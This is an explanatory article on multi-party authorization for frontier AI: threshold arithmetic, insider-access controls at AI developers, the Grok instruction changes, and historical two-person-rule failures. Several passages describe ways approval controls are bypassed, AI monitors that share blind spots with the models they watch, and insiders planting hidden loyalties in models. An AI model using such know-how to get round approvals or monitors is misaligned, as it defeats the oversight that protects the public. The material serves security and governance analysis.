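# Multi-party authorization and threshold control over frontier AI systems

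## What joint control of an AI system means

Joint control of an AI system, also called multi-party authorization, means that no single person, company or government can train the system, deploy it or change its purpose without the consent of others. Companies have long protected money this way by requiring several signatures on a large cheque, so that one dishonest executive cannot empty the account. Proposals for AI apply the idea to frontier systems, which are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Some would require a second person's approval inside a company, while others would give several governments a say over AI chips.

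### The parts of a system

The core of a frontier system is a model, usually a large neural network. Such a network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well at its task. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run or alter the model.

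Producing a model's weights requires chips, data and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months to train the model on billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model by rewarding the answers they want and penalising the others. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

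The remaining part is the instructions, defined broadly as the standing text on how the model should behave, the filters that block certain requests, and the tools and accounts the model may use. These turn a model into a working system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around several models, including GPT-5.

Joint control of an AI system has to handle both physical objects and files. Chips are hard to hide in large numbers, but weights, data, code and instructions can be copied while the original stays in place.

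### Training, deploying and redirecting

A group might want a say over three different acts, and its consent to one need not mean consent to the others.

A gate on training requires approval before a large training run begins, while a gate on deployment requires approval before anyone uses the finished model. Deployment includes both public release and developers' internal use of models for research and engineering. A company that needs outside consent only to sell a model can therefore still use it to build the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about these internal uses.

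Redirecting a system means changing its goals, instructions or permitted uses after it is built. The change is easy to overlook because the system keeps its name and may look the same to most users. An administrator might rewrite the standing instructions or switch off a filter. An engineer might fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models in ordinary research, and that any such run could produce a model that breaks the original's rules.

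The later gates also leave less room for error. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a guarantee processor, a proposed secure component that checks work against agreed rules before letting it run. Training a forbidden model would require tampering with many of these chips. Tampering with a few would be enough to fine-tune or run a model on a small scale in violation of the rules, and getting a powerful model out of the protected hardware might require tampering with only one.

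### Rules and mechanisms

A rule forbids people to act alone. A mechanism leaves them unable to.

Suppose a company's policy requires two directors to approve any change to a model's instructions, but one administrator's password is enough to make the change. This policy is only a rule, and an administrator who breaks it may lose their job but can still make the change. The company has a mechanism if the computer that stores the instructions accepts a change only with signatures from two separate digital keys, held by two people. Proposals for AI hardware go further by building controls into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would release a model's weights only when encrypted, possibly so that only certain other chips could decrypt them, though it notes that early versions may have to compromise on security.

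Mechanisms can enforce only what a machine can check. Forethought, for example, wants a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, but no processor can test whether a system complies. Mechanisms also depend on people. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control (whether anyone can in fact stop the system) from institutional control (whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They argue that technical control gives little protection without institutional control. A keyholder, meaning anyone whose consent counts toward an authorization, adds little safety if they sign whatever they receive.

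### The arithmetic of thresholds

Most designs for joint control use a k-of-n threshold, meaning that any k of the n keyholders can authorize an action and fewer than k cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), intended thresholds for mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests who have to cooperate. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect each of them, but any one of them could then paralyse the group with a veto. With a suitable k and n, a large enough majority can authorize an action, and a large enough minority can block it.

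A k-of-n threshold can fail in two ways. Any k keyholders who collude, or an attacker who compromises k of them, can do everything the whole group could. If n−k+1 keyholders refuse or can't be reached, too few remain to authorize anything. Raising k makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely.

A 3-of-5 scheme requires approval from three of its five keyholders. It therefore prevents two corrupt keyholders from acting without a third, and it still works when two keyholders are absent. It cannot always handle corruption and absence together, because a corrupt keyholder can also withhold approval. If one does so while two others are absent, only two keyholders remain, which is too few to authorize an action.

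Now suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each keyholder, and that success with one makes success with another no more likely. The chance of getting at least three of the five is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. A single keyholder in sole charge would have been a 10% risk, so the threshold has cut the danger by a factor of almost twelve.

That result depends on the keyholders being compromised independently. Suppose all five use signing software from one supplier, and the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising all of them through that supplier. The attacker's overall chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%, and most of the benefit is lost. The table repeats the calculation for every threshold with five keyholders. Its last column assumes that each keyholder is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently.

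| Approvals needed | Attacker can act, independent risks | Attacker can act, shared supplier | Refusals that block | Too many keyholders absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 44% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 1 | 41% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern holds more widely. When keyholders share a supplier, requiring five signatures instead of three barely lowers the risk of misuse and raises the chance of deadlock from under 1% to 41%. Using more than one supplier works better than requiring more signatures. If the weak supplier served only two of the five keyholders, the risk of misuse under the 3-of-5 rule would fall to about 2.2%.

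Something very similar happened on 21 February 2025, when thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The exchange's wallet required at least three signers, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the thieves compromised the computer of one developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the signing software, and altered what the signers saw. The signers saw a routine transfer and approved it without checking the full details on their hardware devices, and the money went to the thieves. None of the signers had been corrupted, and all their signatures were genuine.

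Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), writing for the US standards agency NIST in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, warned that a threshold by itself does not make a system more secure than an ordinary one, because the extra components and the channels between them can give an attacker more targets. Some designs therefore spread the components across different operators, vendors and operating systems. The people who hold the keys also need to be independent of one another. If five officials hold keys but all owe their jobs to one president, a single threat may sway them all.

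### Why people propose it

The most dramatic reason for joint control is to stop a small group from seizing power. Forethought observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed one leader and could replace those people would remove this check. Joint control would restore part of it by requiring the leader to get other people's approval before training, deploying or redirecting the systems. Forethought accepts that someone strong enough to attempt a coup might abolish the safeguards first, but argues that many usurpers are opportunists who act only when an opening appears, and that other powerful parties may defend a safeguard they already have. This argument is more convincing for an arrangement with outside signatories than for a company policy that the chief executive can rewrite.

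Joint control is different from shared access, which Forethought also recommends for many capabilities. If five organisations can each use a powerful model freely, none of them has a monopoly, but any one of them can misuse it. This is a 1-of-5 threshold, the top row of the table.

Theft and sabotage by insiders are a more everyday reason for joint control. Many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The company's first line of defence is to give access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and spread an unrestricted version. A saboteur could instead train a hidden loyalty into the model. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider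 threat, because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. A keyholder whom they cannot dismiss is better placed to stop them than ordinary corporate security, which answers to them.

Rivals need reassurance too. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and that countries face the same problem. A rival has more reason to trust a promise of restraint if the other side cannot proceed without the rival's signature. The rival must also be able to check that nobody can bypass the signature requirement, which is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for model weights to be protected against insiders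 in a way that another party can verify, and cautions that security good enough to resist the most capable states could take many years. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed, so that each bloc could trust the device without trusting the other's processor.

Some advocates also worry that a group in sole control of very powerful AI might settle, for everyone and perhaps permanently, what sort of future is worth having. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* that what people decide they want should not depend on who wins the contest for money and power. Forethought proposes aiming for what it calls viatopia, an intermediate condition from which society could still reach something close to the best possible future, even though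 nobody yet knows what that would be. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accordingly asks such a project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). A sole controller could promise to leave these questions open until more people had a part in answering them, but could also change course later, and nobody could enforce the promise. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* therefore calls for impartial governance that keeps any individual from taking over the process of reflection. Joint control is one possible way to provide this, and it makes the promise credible to the extent that other keyholders can actually refuse to go along with a change of course.

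People might not use the extra time well. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, suspects that competition has kept bad thinking in check, and that without it societies may adopt bad ideas and keep them. Dai guesses that the likely loss from poor deliberation is more than half of the future's potential value, and Christiano guesses about a fifth. Neither guess is a good argument for letting a few people make an early, irreversible decision. Christiano is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, which in threshold terms means setting k very high for irreversible acts.

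### Four tests

The proposals differ so much in scale that comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. Who can act alone? A headcount of keyholders can mislead. Shamir describes a company that gives ordinary executives one piece of a signing key, vice-presidents two and the president three. Three pieces make a signature, so the president signs alone. An administrator with a master password is in the same position.

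2. Who can block? Any n−k+1 keyholders can, and so can outsiders who control something the system needs, such as electricity or replacement chips. It also matters what a refusal does. Withholding a signature may prevent a new training run and yet have no effect on a system that is already running.

3. What can be copied? Keyholders who guard one set of weights have no hold over a second set somewhere else, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Data and code are also files. Even a model's answers have value to a copier, who can use them to train an imitation.

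4. Who can change the rules? Somebody has to be able to replace a keyholder, repair a fault or adjust the threshold. For rules built into chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and a smaller majority to alter a setting within fixed limits. The limits matter a great deal: if three of five keyholders can amend a rule that demands four signatures, the real threshold is three.

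## Two-person approval inside AI companies

The simplest form of joint control over an AI system operates within a single company. An employee who wants to copy a model's weights or change what the model does must first get a colleague's approval. AI companies already do this to some extent, mostly to protect weights from theft.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has to move a model's weights to a new group of servers. The engineer signs in with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in, and states which files the job needs and why. The approval software sends the request to a second employee, who should know enough about the work to judge whether it needs the weights and whether narrower access would do. If the second employee agrees, the software issues a temporary credential that opens those files and expires automatically after,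 say, four hours. The storage system records every file the engineer opens or copies.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Making approvals expire may protect the weights as much as requiring a second signature. Suppose forty engineers each need the weights once a year, for four hours. If approvals never expire, by the end of the year all forty can copy the weights at any time. If each approval expires after four hours, someone holds a working credential for at most 160 of the year's 8,760 hours, and there is no credential to steal the rest of the time.

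The second employee approves access to the files but doesn't watch how they are used. Under a full two-person rule, each person could see and stop what the other does. Approval alone stops people who have no good reason for access, but an engineer could use a genuine task to get approval and then steal the weights. The theft may show up in the log only afterwards, which is one reason Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights.

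### How one person can still get through

An administrator with full control of the approval software can act alone, even if the company has a 2-of-n threshold on paper. They could add a second account to the list of approvers and use it to approve their own request. They could also lower the required number of approvals from two to one, or skip the software, issue a credential directly, and then delete the log entry.

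The usual remedy is to require two people for changes to the approval software and the list of approvers as well, and to send the logs somewhere the administrator can't edit them. The US National Security Agency turned to a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, who had been one, leaked its files. At Anthropic, some changes to security code need additional reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Emergency access is harder to eliminate, because someone has to be able to repair the system when no second approver is available. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work in 2025.

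An executive can defeat the two-person rule without touching the software. If the engineer and the approver both report to the executive, the executive can tell one to make a request and the other to approve it. Cryptography can't prevent this, because both signatures are genuine, and the log looks normal. The second approver has to be someone whose pay and job the executive doesn't control, and who knows enough to recognise a bad request.

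### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic published a plan for multi-party authorization in October 2024. By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, multi-party authorization was one of more than 100 security controls it had in place. OpenAI said in June 2024 that its internal access service can require several approvals for sensitive resources, including model weights, and can make that access temporary. Google DeepMind's need-to-know rules also aim to leave few people with standing access.

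Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect model weights against criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anyone who can file a request in the approval system is therefore a sophisticated insider, so the standard doesn't promise protection against the people the approval step screens. Anthropic makes a more modest claim for the control, that an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights.

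Anthropic made this exclusion in the same month it activated the standard. Until 14 May 2025 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the standard exists mainly to stop large numbers of people from getting an unguarded model's help with weapons. They were more likely to get that help by tricking the public model than through a theft, so the few employees able to steal weights added little to the risk. That may be right about amateur weapon-makers, but it doesn't address a seizure of power, for which one well-placed insider could be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still left sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that defending against them would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved.

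People also disagree about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by other companies, whose staff may be able to reach the machines. On one reading, these staff are sophisticated insiders, because the definition is based on access to "systems that process model weights" rather than permission to use the weights. Critics object that this would quietly exclude hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic and whose employers may compete with it. On the other reading, they are outsiders, and the policy's rules for suppliers and third-party environments apply to them.

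The text somewhat supports the second reading, because the definitions are in a footnote to the words "internal employees" and Anthropic separately requires its partners to have their own insider-threat protections and access approvals. But on that reading Anthropic has taken on a harder task, since the scope explicitly includes corporate espionage teams. On either reading, a technician who can tamper with a server may not need to file a request.

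### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer. It also gave the field a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
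| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 sound alike but aren't the same. RAND's third level includes insiders of the kind that Anthropic's standard leaves out.

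*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft of requirements for the top security level, sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. People at the highest sensitivity level are custodians of the weights, and at least one custodian must take part in any operation on them. The draft requires the company to enforce this technically, either with an approval workflow or by splitting the cryptographic key so that no one person holds all of it. Two authorized people must be present inside the secure zones at all times, and a custodian must escort anyone who is not a custodian, including visiting repair technicians.

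Custodians would go through interviews, fresh screening every 13 months and close monitoring of their work on sensitive systems. They would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The draft repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the pairs, so that two people have less chance to conspire. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a major state, and suggest that government may have to help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security.

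None of this is binding yet. The drafters hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force thought it likely that, on the default path, AI would be automating AI research before any developer reached SL5.

### The chief executive as an insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, together with compartments, controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. The argument must also cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and the possibility that someone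 modifies a model without permission.

This is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan, in a separate column of the same table, is weaker on this point. The company intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for warning signs, including suspicious behaviour by employees, which it calls "eyes on everything". Such a system might well catch a chief executive misusing a model, but it wouldn't stop them, and somebody would have to be willing to act on the alert.

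Anthropic says that it can't unilaterally commit to the industry column, because a careful developer that held back would let careless ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier, stricter versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The competitive argument is reasonable when applied to pausing, but much less convincing when applied to a second signature on the chief executive's access, which would take minutes. Dividing a research staff into sealed compartments would be a much greater burden, so the argument has some force against that part of the recommendation.

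Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The recommendation about chief executives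 therefore now applies to Anthropic on its own terms, though Anthropic remains free not to follow it. Version 3.4 was still the newest version that Anthropic listed on 2 December.

The CEO faces some checks on larger decisions. The CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together approve the company's risk reports and the development plans that follow from them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve. The CEO and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but only the board can adopt them, after consulting the trust. These checks apply to formal decisions and don't physically prevent someone with enough access from using a model in secret.

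### Changing the instructions

People can misuse a model without stealing it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change broke company policy and bypassed xAI's existing review process for such changes.

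In an earlier incident in February, Grok's instructions had told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval.

After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions. Publication is a good idea because it lets outsiders notice a change that insiders are afraid to question. But readers need some way to know that the system is running the published text. A developer can also redirect a model by training it further, which the published instructions wouldn't show.

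In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to an update to the code that fed the chatbot its instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI did not say that anyone had evaded review. A second approver would not necessarily have prevented the incident, because two people can approve a change in good faith and both fail to see what it will do.

### Review when AI writes the code

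Two-person review depends on the second person having time to read the code. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer used to produce 100 lines a day and a colleague could check 400 lines an hour, reviewing a day's code took 15 minutes. At 45 times the volume, it would take more than eleven hours, so the colleague would have to skim the code or leave the reading to a machine.

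AI already does much of the review. In 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes. In February 2026, the company described how it monitored Claude for harmful actions when employees used the model for coding. An AI supervisor examined at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of staff, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest. A human researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

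In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks designed to be subtle, and a larger share of simpler ones. That is probably better than a tired person would manage. But Anthropic had not tested the filter that discarded alarms. The supervisor, the filter and the system they watched were also all versions of Claude. Models from one developer may share blind spots, and someone able to plant a hidden loyalty in one might be able to plant it in the others. A second Claude may therefore add less protection than an independent approver would.

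Human approval can keep up if companies save it for a few actions. Requests to copy weights should be rare, as should changes to the approval software or to a chatbot's standing instructions. Thiergart and colleagues draw a similar line by allowing only tested and signed code to run near the weights, while letting AI systems elsewhere on the secure network run experiments, in confined environments, with code that humans have not fully reviewed. Limiting approval this way works better against theft of the weights than against redirection of the AI. A few altered lines in an ordinary program that prepares training data could change the next model's values, and nobody would think to send those lines to the weight custodians for approval.

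### Approvers with one employer

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends spreading decisions within an AI project so that its leaders can't secretly use its systems for their own ends. It proposes writing down what the AI may do for anyone, including the people in charge, and training it to refuse help with seizing power. An executive who wanted such help would then have to get the rules or the model changed, which would give other people a chance to object. The paper also calls for audits to find hidden loyalties in the AI, and for strong security against staff who might plant them.

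They also propose that the developer tell outsiders about its models' capabilities and rules, and explain how it uses its computing power internally. This matters for two-person approval because an approver who sees one request at a time may find each one harmless. The approver could refuse much more easily after seeing that a single team has taken a third of the company's chips for an unexplained project.

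Two employees who refuse to approve something the leadership wants are refusing their employer, who can dismiss them. They usually also share a financial interest in the company's success, and probably a belief that its work is important and urgent. In-house approval is therefore a good defence against a stolen account or a lone thief, whose interests differ from everyone else's, but a poor one against the company's own leadership.

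Anthropic applies a stricter standard when it picks outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). An approver on the company's payroll wouldn't meet that standard. According to the same announcement, Anthropic gave a team from METR access like an employee's, which removes one common objection, that outsiders know too little to judge.

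METR has also gained more freedom to speak about its reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR can therefore tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, but these arrangements do not require Anthropic to get METR's approval before training or deploying a model.

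## How two-person rules have failed in practice

AI companies have used two-person approval for only a few years and have published little about how it fails. Other organisations have more experience. The US Air Force has relied on two-person rules for nuclear weapons since the Cold War, the National Security Agency (NSA) adopted one after Snowden's leaks, and cryptocurrency firms protect large sums by requiring several digital signatures. All of them have had public failures, mostly from causes that could easily arise at an AI company.

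### Four keys to launch a missile

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile kept in an underground silo. During the Cold War, two officers in a buried launch control centre looked after ten of them. To launch, the officers had to decode an order, authenticate it with codes from a locked safe, and turn two keys at the same moment. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both by hand.

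Those two key turns counted as one vote, and a second vote had to come from another launch control centre or an airborne command post. MPR's *Nuclear missile crew have a weird job* (1988), in which a crew demonstrated the procedure for a radio reporter, put the requirement at four key turns in two separate capsules.

The second crew was probably the more valuable protection. Two officers who spend long shifts together underground might talk each other into something. The computer security researcher Matt Blaze raises this worry about the Titan II, another Cold War missile, whose launch keys were kept in a safe with a separate padlock for each officer. Padlocks don't help if close co-workers are open to the same temptations and irrational ideas, as they may be. A crew in a different bunker is less likely to share them.

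Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a prominent critic of nuclear command systems, said he had found a way to launch missiles alone. The evidence for this is thin. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum reported the claim in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), but didn't describe the method and gave the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another. He also called Blair a wing commander, while the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair* describes a more junior job, with responsibility for ten missiles and backup responsibility for 40 more.

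In 1978, Rosenbaum described in Harper's a way for one officer to turn both keys, based on conversations with missile crewmen. The officer would overpower his partner, tie a spoon to the far key as a lever, and pull the spoon with a string while turning the near key by hand. This might well have turned both keys, but it would have produced only one of the two votes needed for a launch.

Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, writes in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that Blair later took the claim back. Huessy cites a 2019 report in which Blair stressed that only the president could authorize a launch. That doesn't settle the matter, because a crew may be physically able to launch without authority. Blair's claim is best treated as unproven testimony from someone who knew the equipment.

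### A lock that everyone could open

Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had coded locks installed on Minuteman missiles so that the two launch officers could not launch them without the code, even if both wanted to. But Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, quietly set the combination to eight zeros, according to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). Its commanders worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with an authorized one. McNamara learned of this only in January 2004, when Blair told him, and he asked who had authorized it.

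The military denied to the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman, in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. In the 1973 launch manual, the normal setting of the code switches was eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. The March 1978 version included such a step. Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres to eliminate their "independent launch capability".

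A manual, a checklist and the memories of former crew members support the claim that the code was all zeros, but it has been flatly denied. The official history is harder to dispute and covers a more important point, that crews had the code in their bunker until 1977. Whatever the code was, the lock could not have stopped two officers who both wanted to launch.

Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would work more frequent shifts and need to sleep during them. Blair writes that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-man rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. To let one officer sleep officially, the Air Force needed something to stop the other from launching, so from 1977 higher command sent the code as part of the launch order. This made the missiles safer than they had been under a rule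 that assumed both officers were always awake.

Crews had worked around the launch rules even earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts how officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles onto alert. The second launch centre wasn't ready, so they improvised a way for one centre to launch alone. People most want to skip a second approval in emergencies, when a mistaken launch is also most likely.

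### Five signatures from one company

The clearest case of one party holding enough keys to act alone is the theft from Ronin, the payment network behind the video game Axie Infinity. On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth roughly $600 million. Each withdrawal from the network needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators.

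Sky Mavis, the company that made Axie Infinity, ran four of the Ronin network's nine validators, and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021, the DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to help the company handle a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems a few months later, they got the company's four keys and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature they needed to approve withdrawals.

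This evidence is strong because Sky Mavis published the embarrassing details itself, and anyone can see the withdrawals on the public blockchain. The 5-of-9 threshold had come to depend on a single company's security. The company didn't notice the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine and promising to add validators run by other organisations. The new validators were the better remedy. A threshold of eight forces a thief to compromise validators at more than one company, but it also means that no withdrawal can go through when any two validators are unavailable.

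### Checks that nobody made

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles, in two racks of six, onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were being retired and should all have had dummy warheads, but the six in one rack still had nuclear warheads.

The Air Force's investigation found that personnel had missed several chances to notice the warheads. Staff at the storage site did not inspect all the missiles as required. The crew that towed the racks to the aircraft started work before the inspection was complete. The munitions control centre did not check the missiles' status in its database, and the bomber's navigator examined only the rack with the dummies. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana, where it sat for hours more before airmen discovered the warheads. Nobody knew they were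 missing for about 36 hours.

The account is probably reliable, since the Air Force published findings against its own staff. Nobody at Minot seems to have intended harm. Each group could assume that another had checked or would check.

People may take less care when they know someone else is also checking. Sagan calls this social shirking in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about why adding guards may not make nuclear sites more secure. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad requests. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, which is less than the one reviewer caught alone.

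People can also protect one another from scrutiny. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force eventually implicated more than 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, including some who had known about the cheating and said nothing. Most could have passed honestly, but their commanders treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion, so the officers had a common reason to cheat and to keep quiet. The case shows that a colleague's presence does little to prevent misconduct when both people have the same incentive to take part, though it doesn't show that any of these officers would have helped with an unauthorized launch.

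Other protections can keep a lapse from becoming a disaster. In July 2008, three missile officers at Minot fell asleep while guarding a container of launch codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the codes stayed in locked boxes throughout and that the Air Force had already replaced them, so they would have been useless to a thief.

### Signers who saw the wrong transaction

In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the signers approved the transaction themselves, but they all relied on the same false display. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written. The thieves could then empty the wallet without any more signatures.

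Two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, investigated for Bybit and found that the thieves had planted code in the wallet supplier's website two days before the theft. The code affected only chosen targets, including Bybit, so the supplier's other customers saw nothing odd. The thieves restored the original code about two minutes after the theft. The signers could have checked the transaction independently on their hardware devices, but the devices displayed it as technical data that was very hard to interpret.

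Sagan calls this kind of failure a common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. One person might have stopped the theft by using a different program that translated the transaction into plain language.

In the Bybit theft, the disguised request mattered as much as the shared screen. The signers thought they were approving one payment, but they were giving up their power to approve payments. An AI company could be tricked the same way if a request to move some files also changed the list of approvers. Software should display changes to the approval rules separately, in a form that nobody could mistake for ordinary work.

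Sagan also points out that each added person could be a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal and any guard can let a thief in, then ten guards bring the risk to almost 10%. A second approver doesn't create this problem if both people must agree to every action, but the problem returns if the company gives approvers their own access to the weights to help them judge requests. Approvers should be able to see a description of the files and the purpose of the request, but not copy the files.

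### A rule the NSA was slow to carry out

The NSA had no two-person rule for its approximately 1,000 system administrators when Edward Snowden held that job as a contractor. He had wide access to the agency's computers, and between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, by the Defense Department's count.

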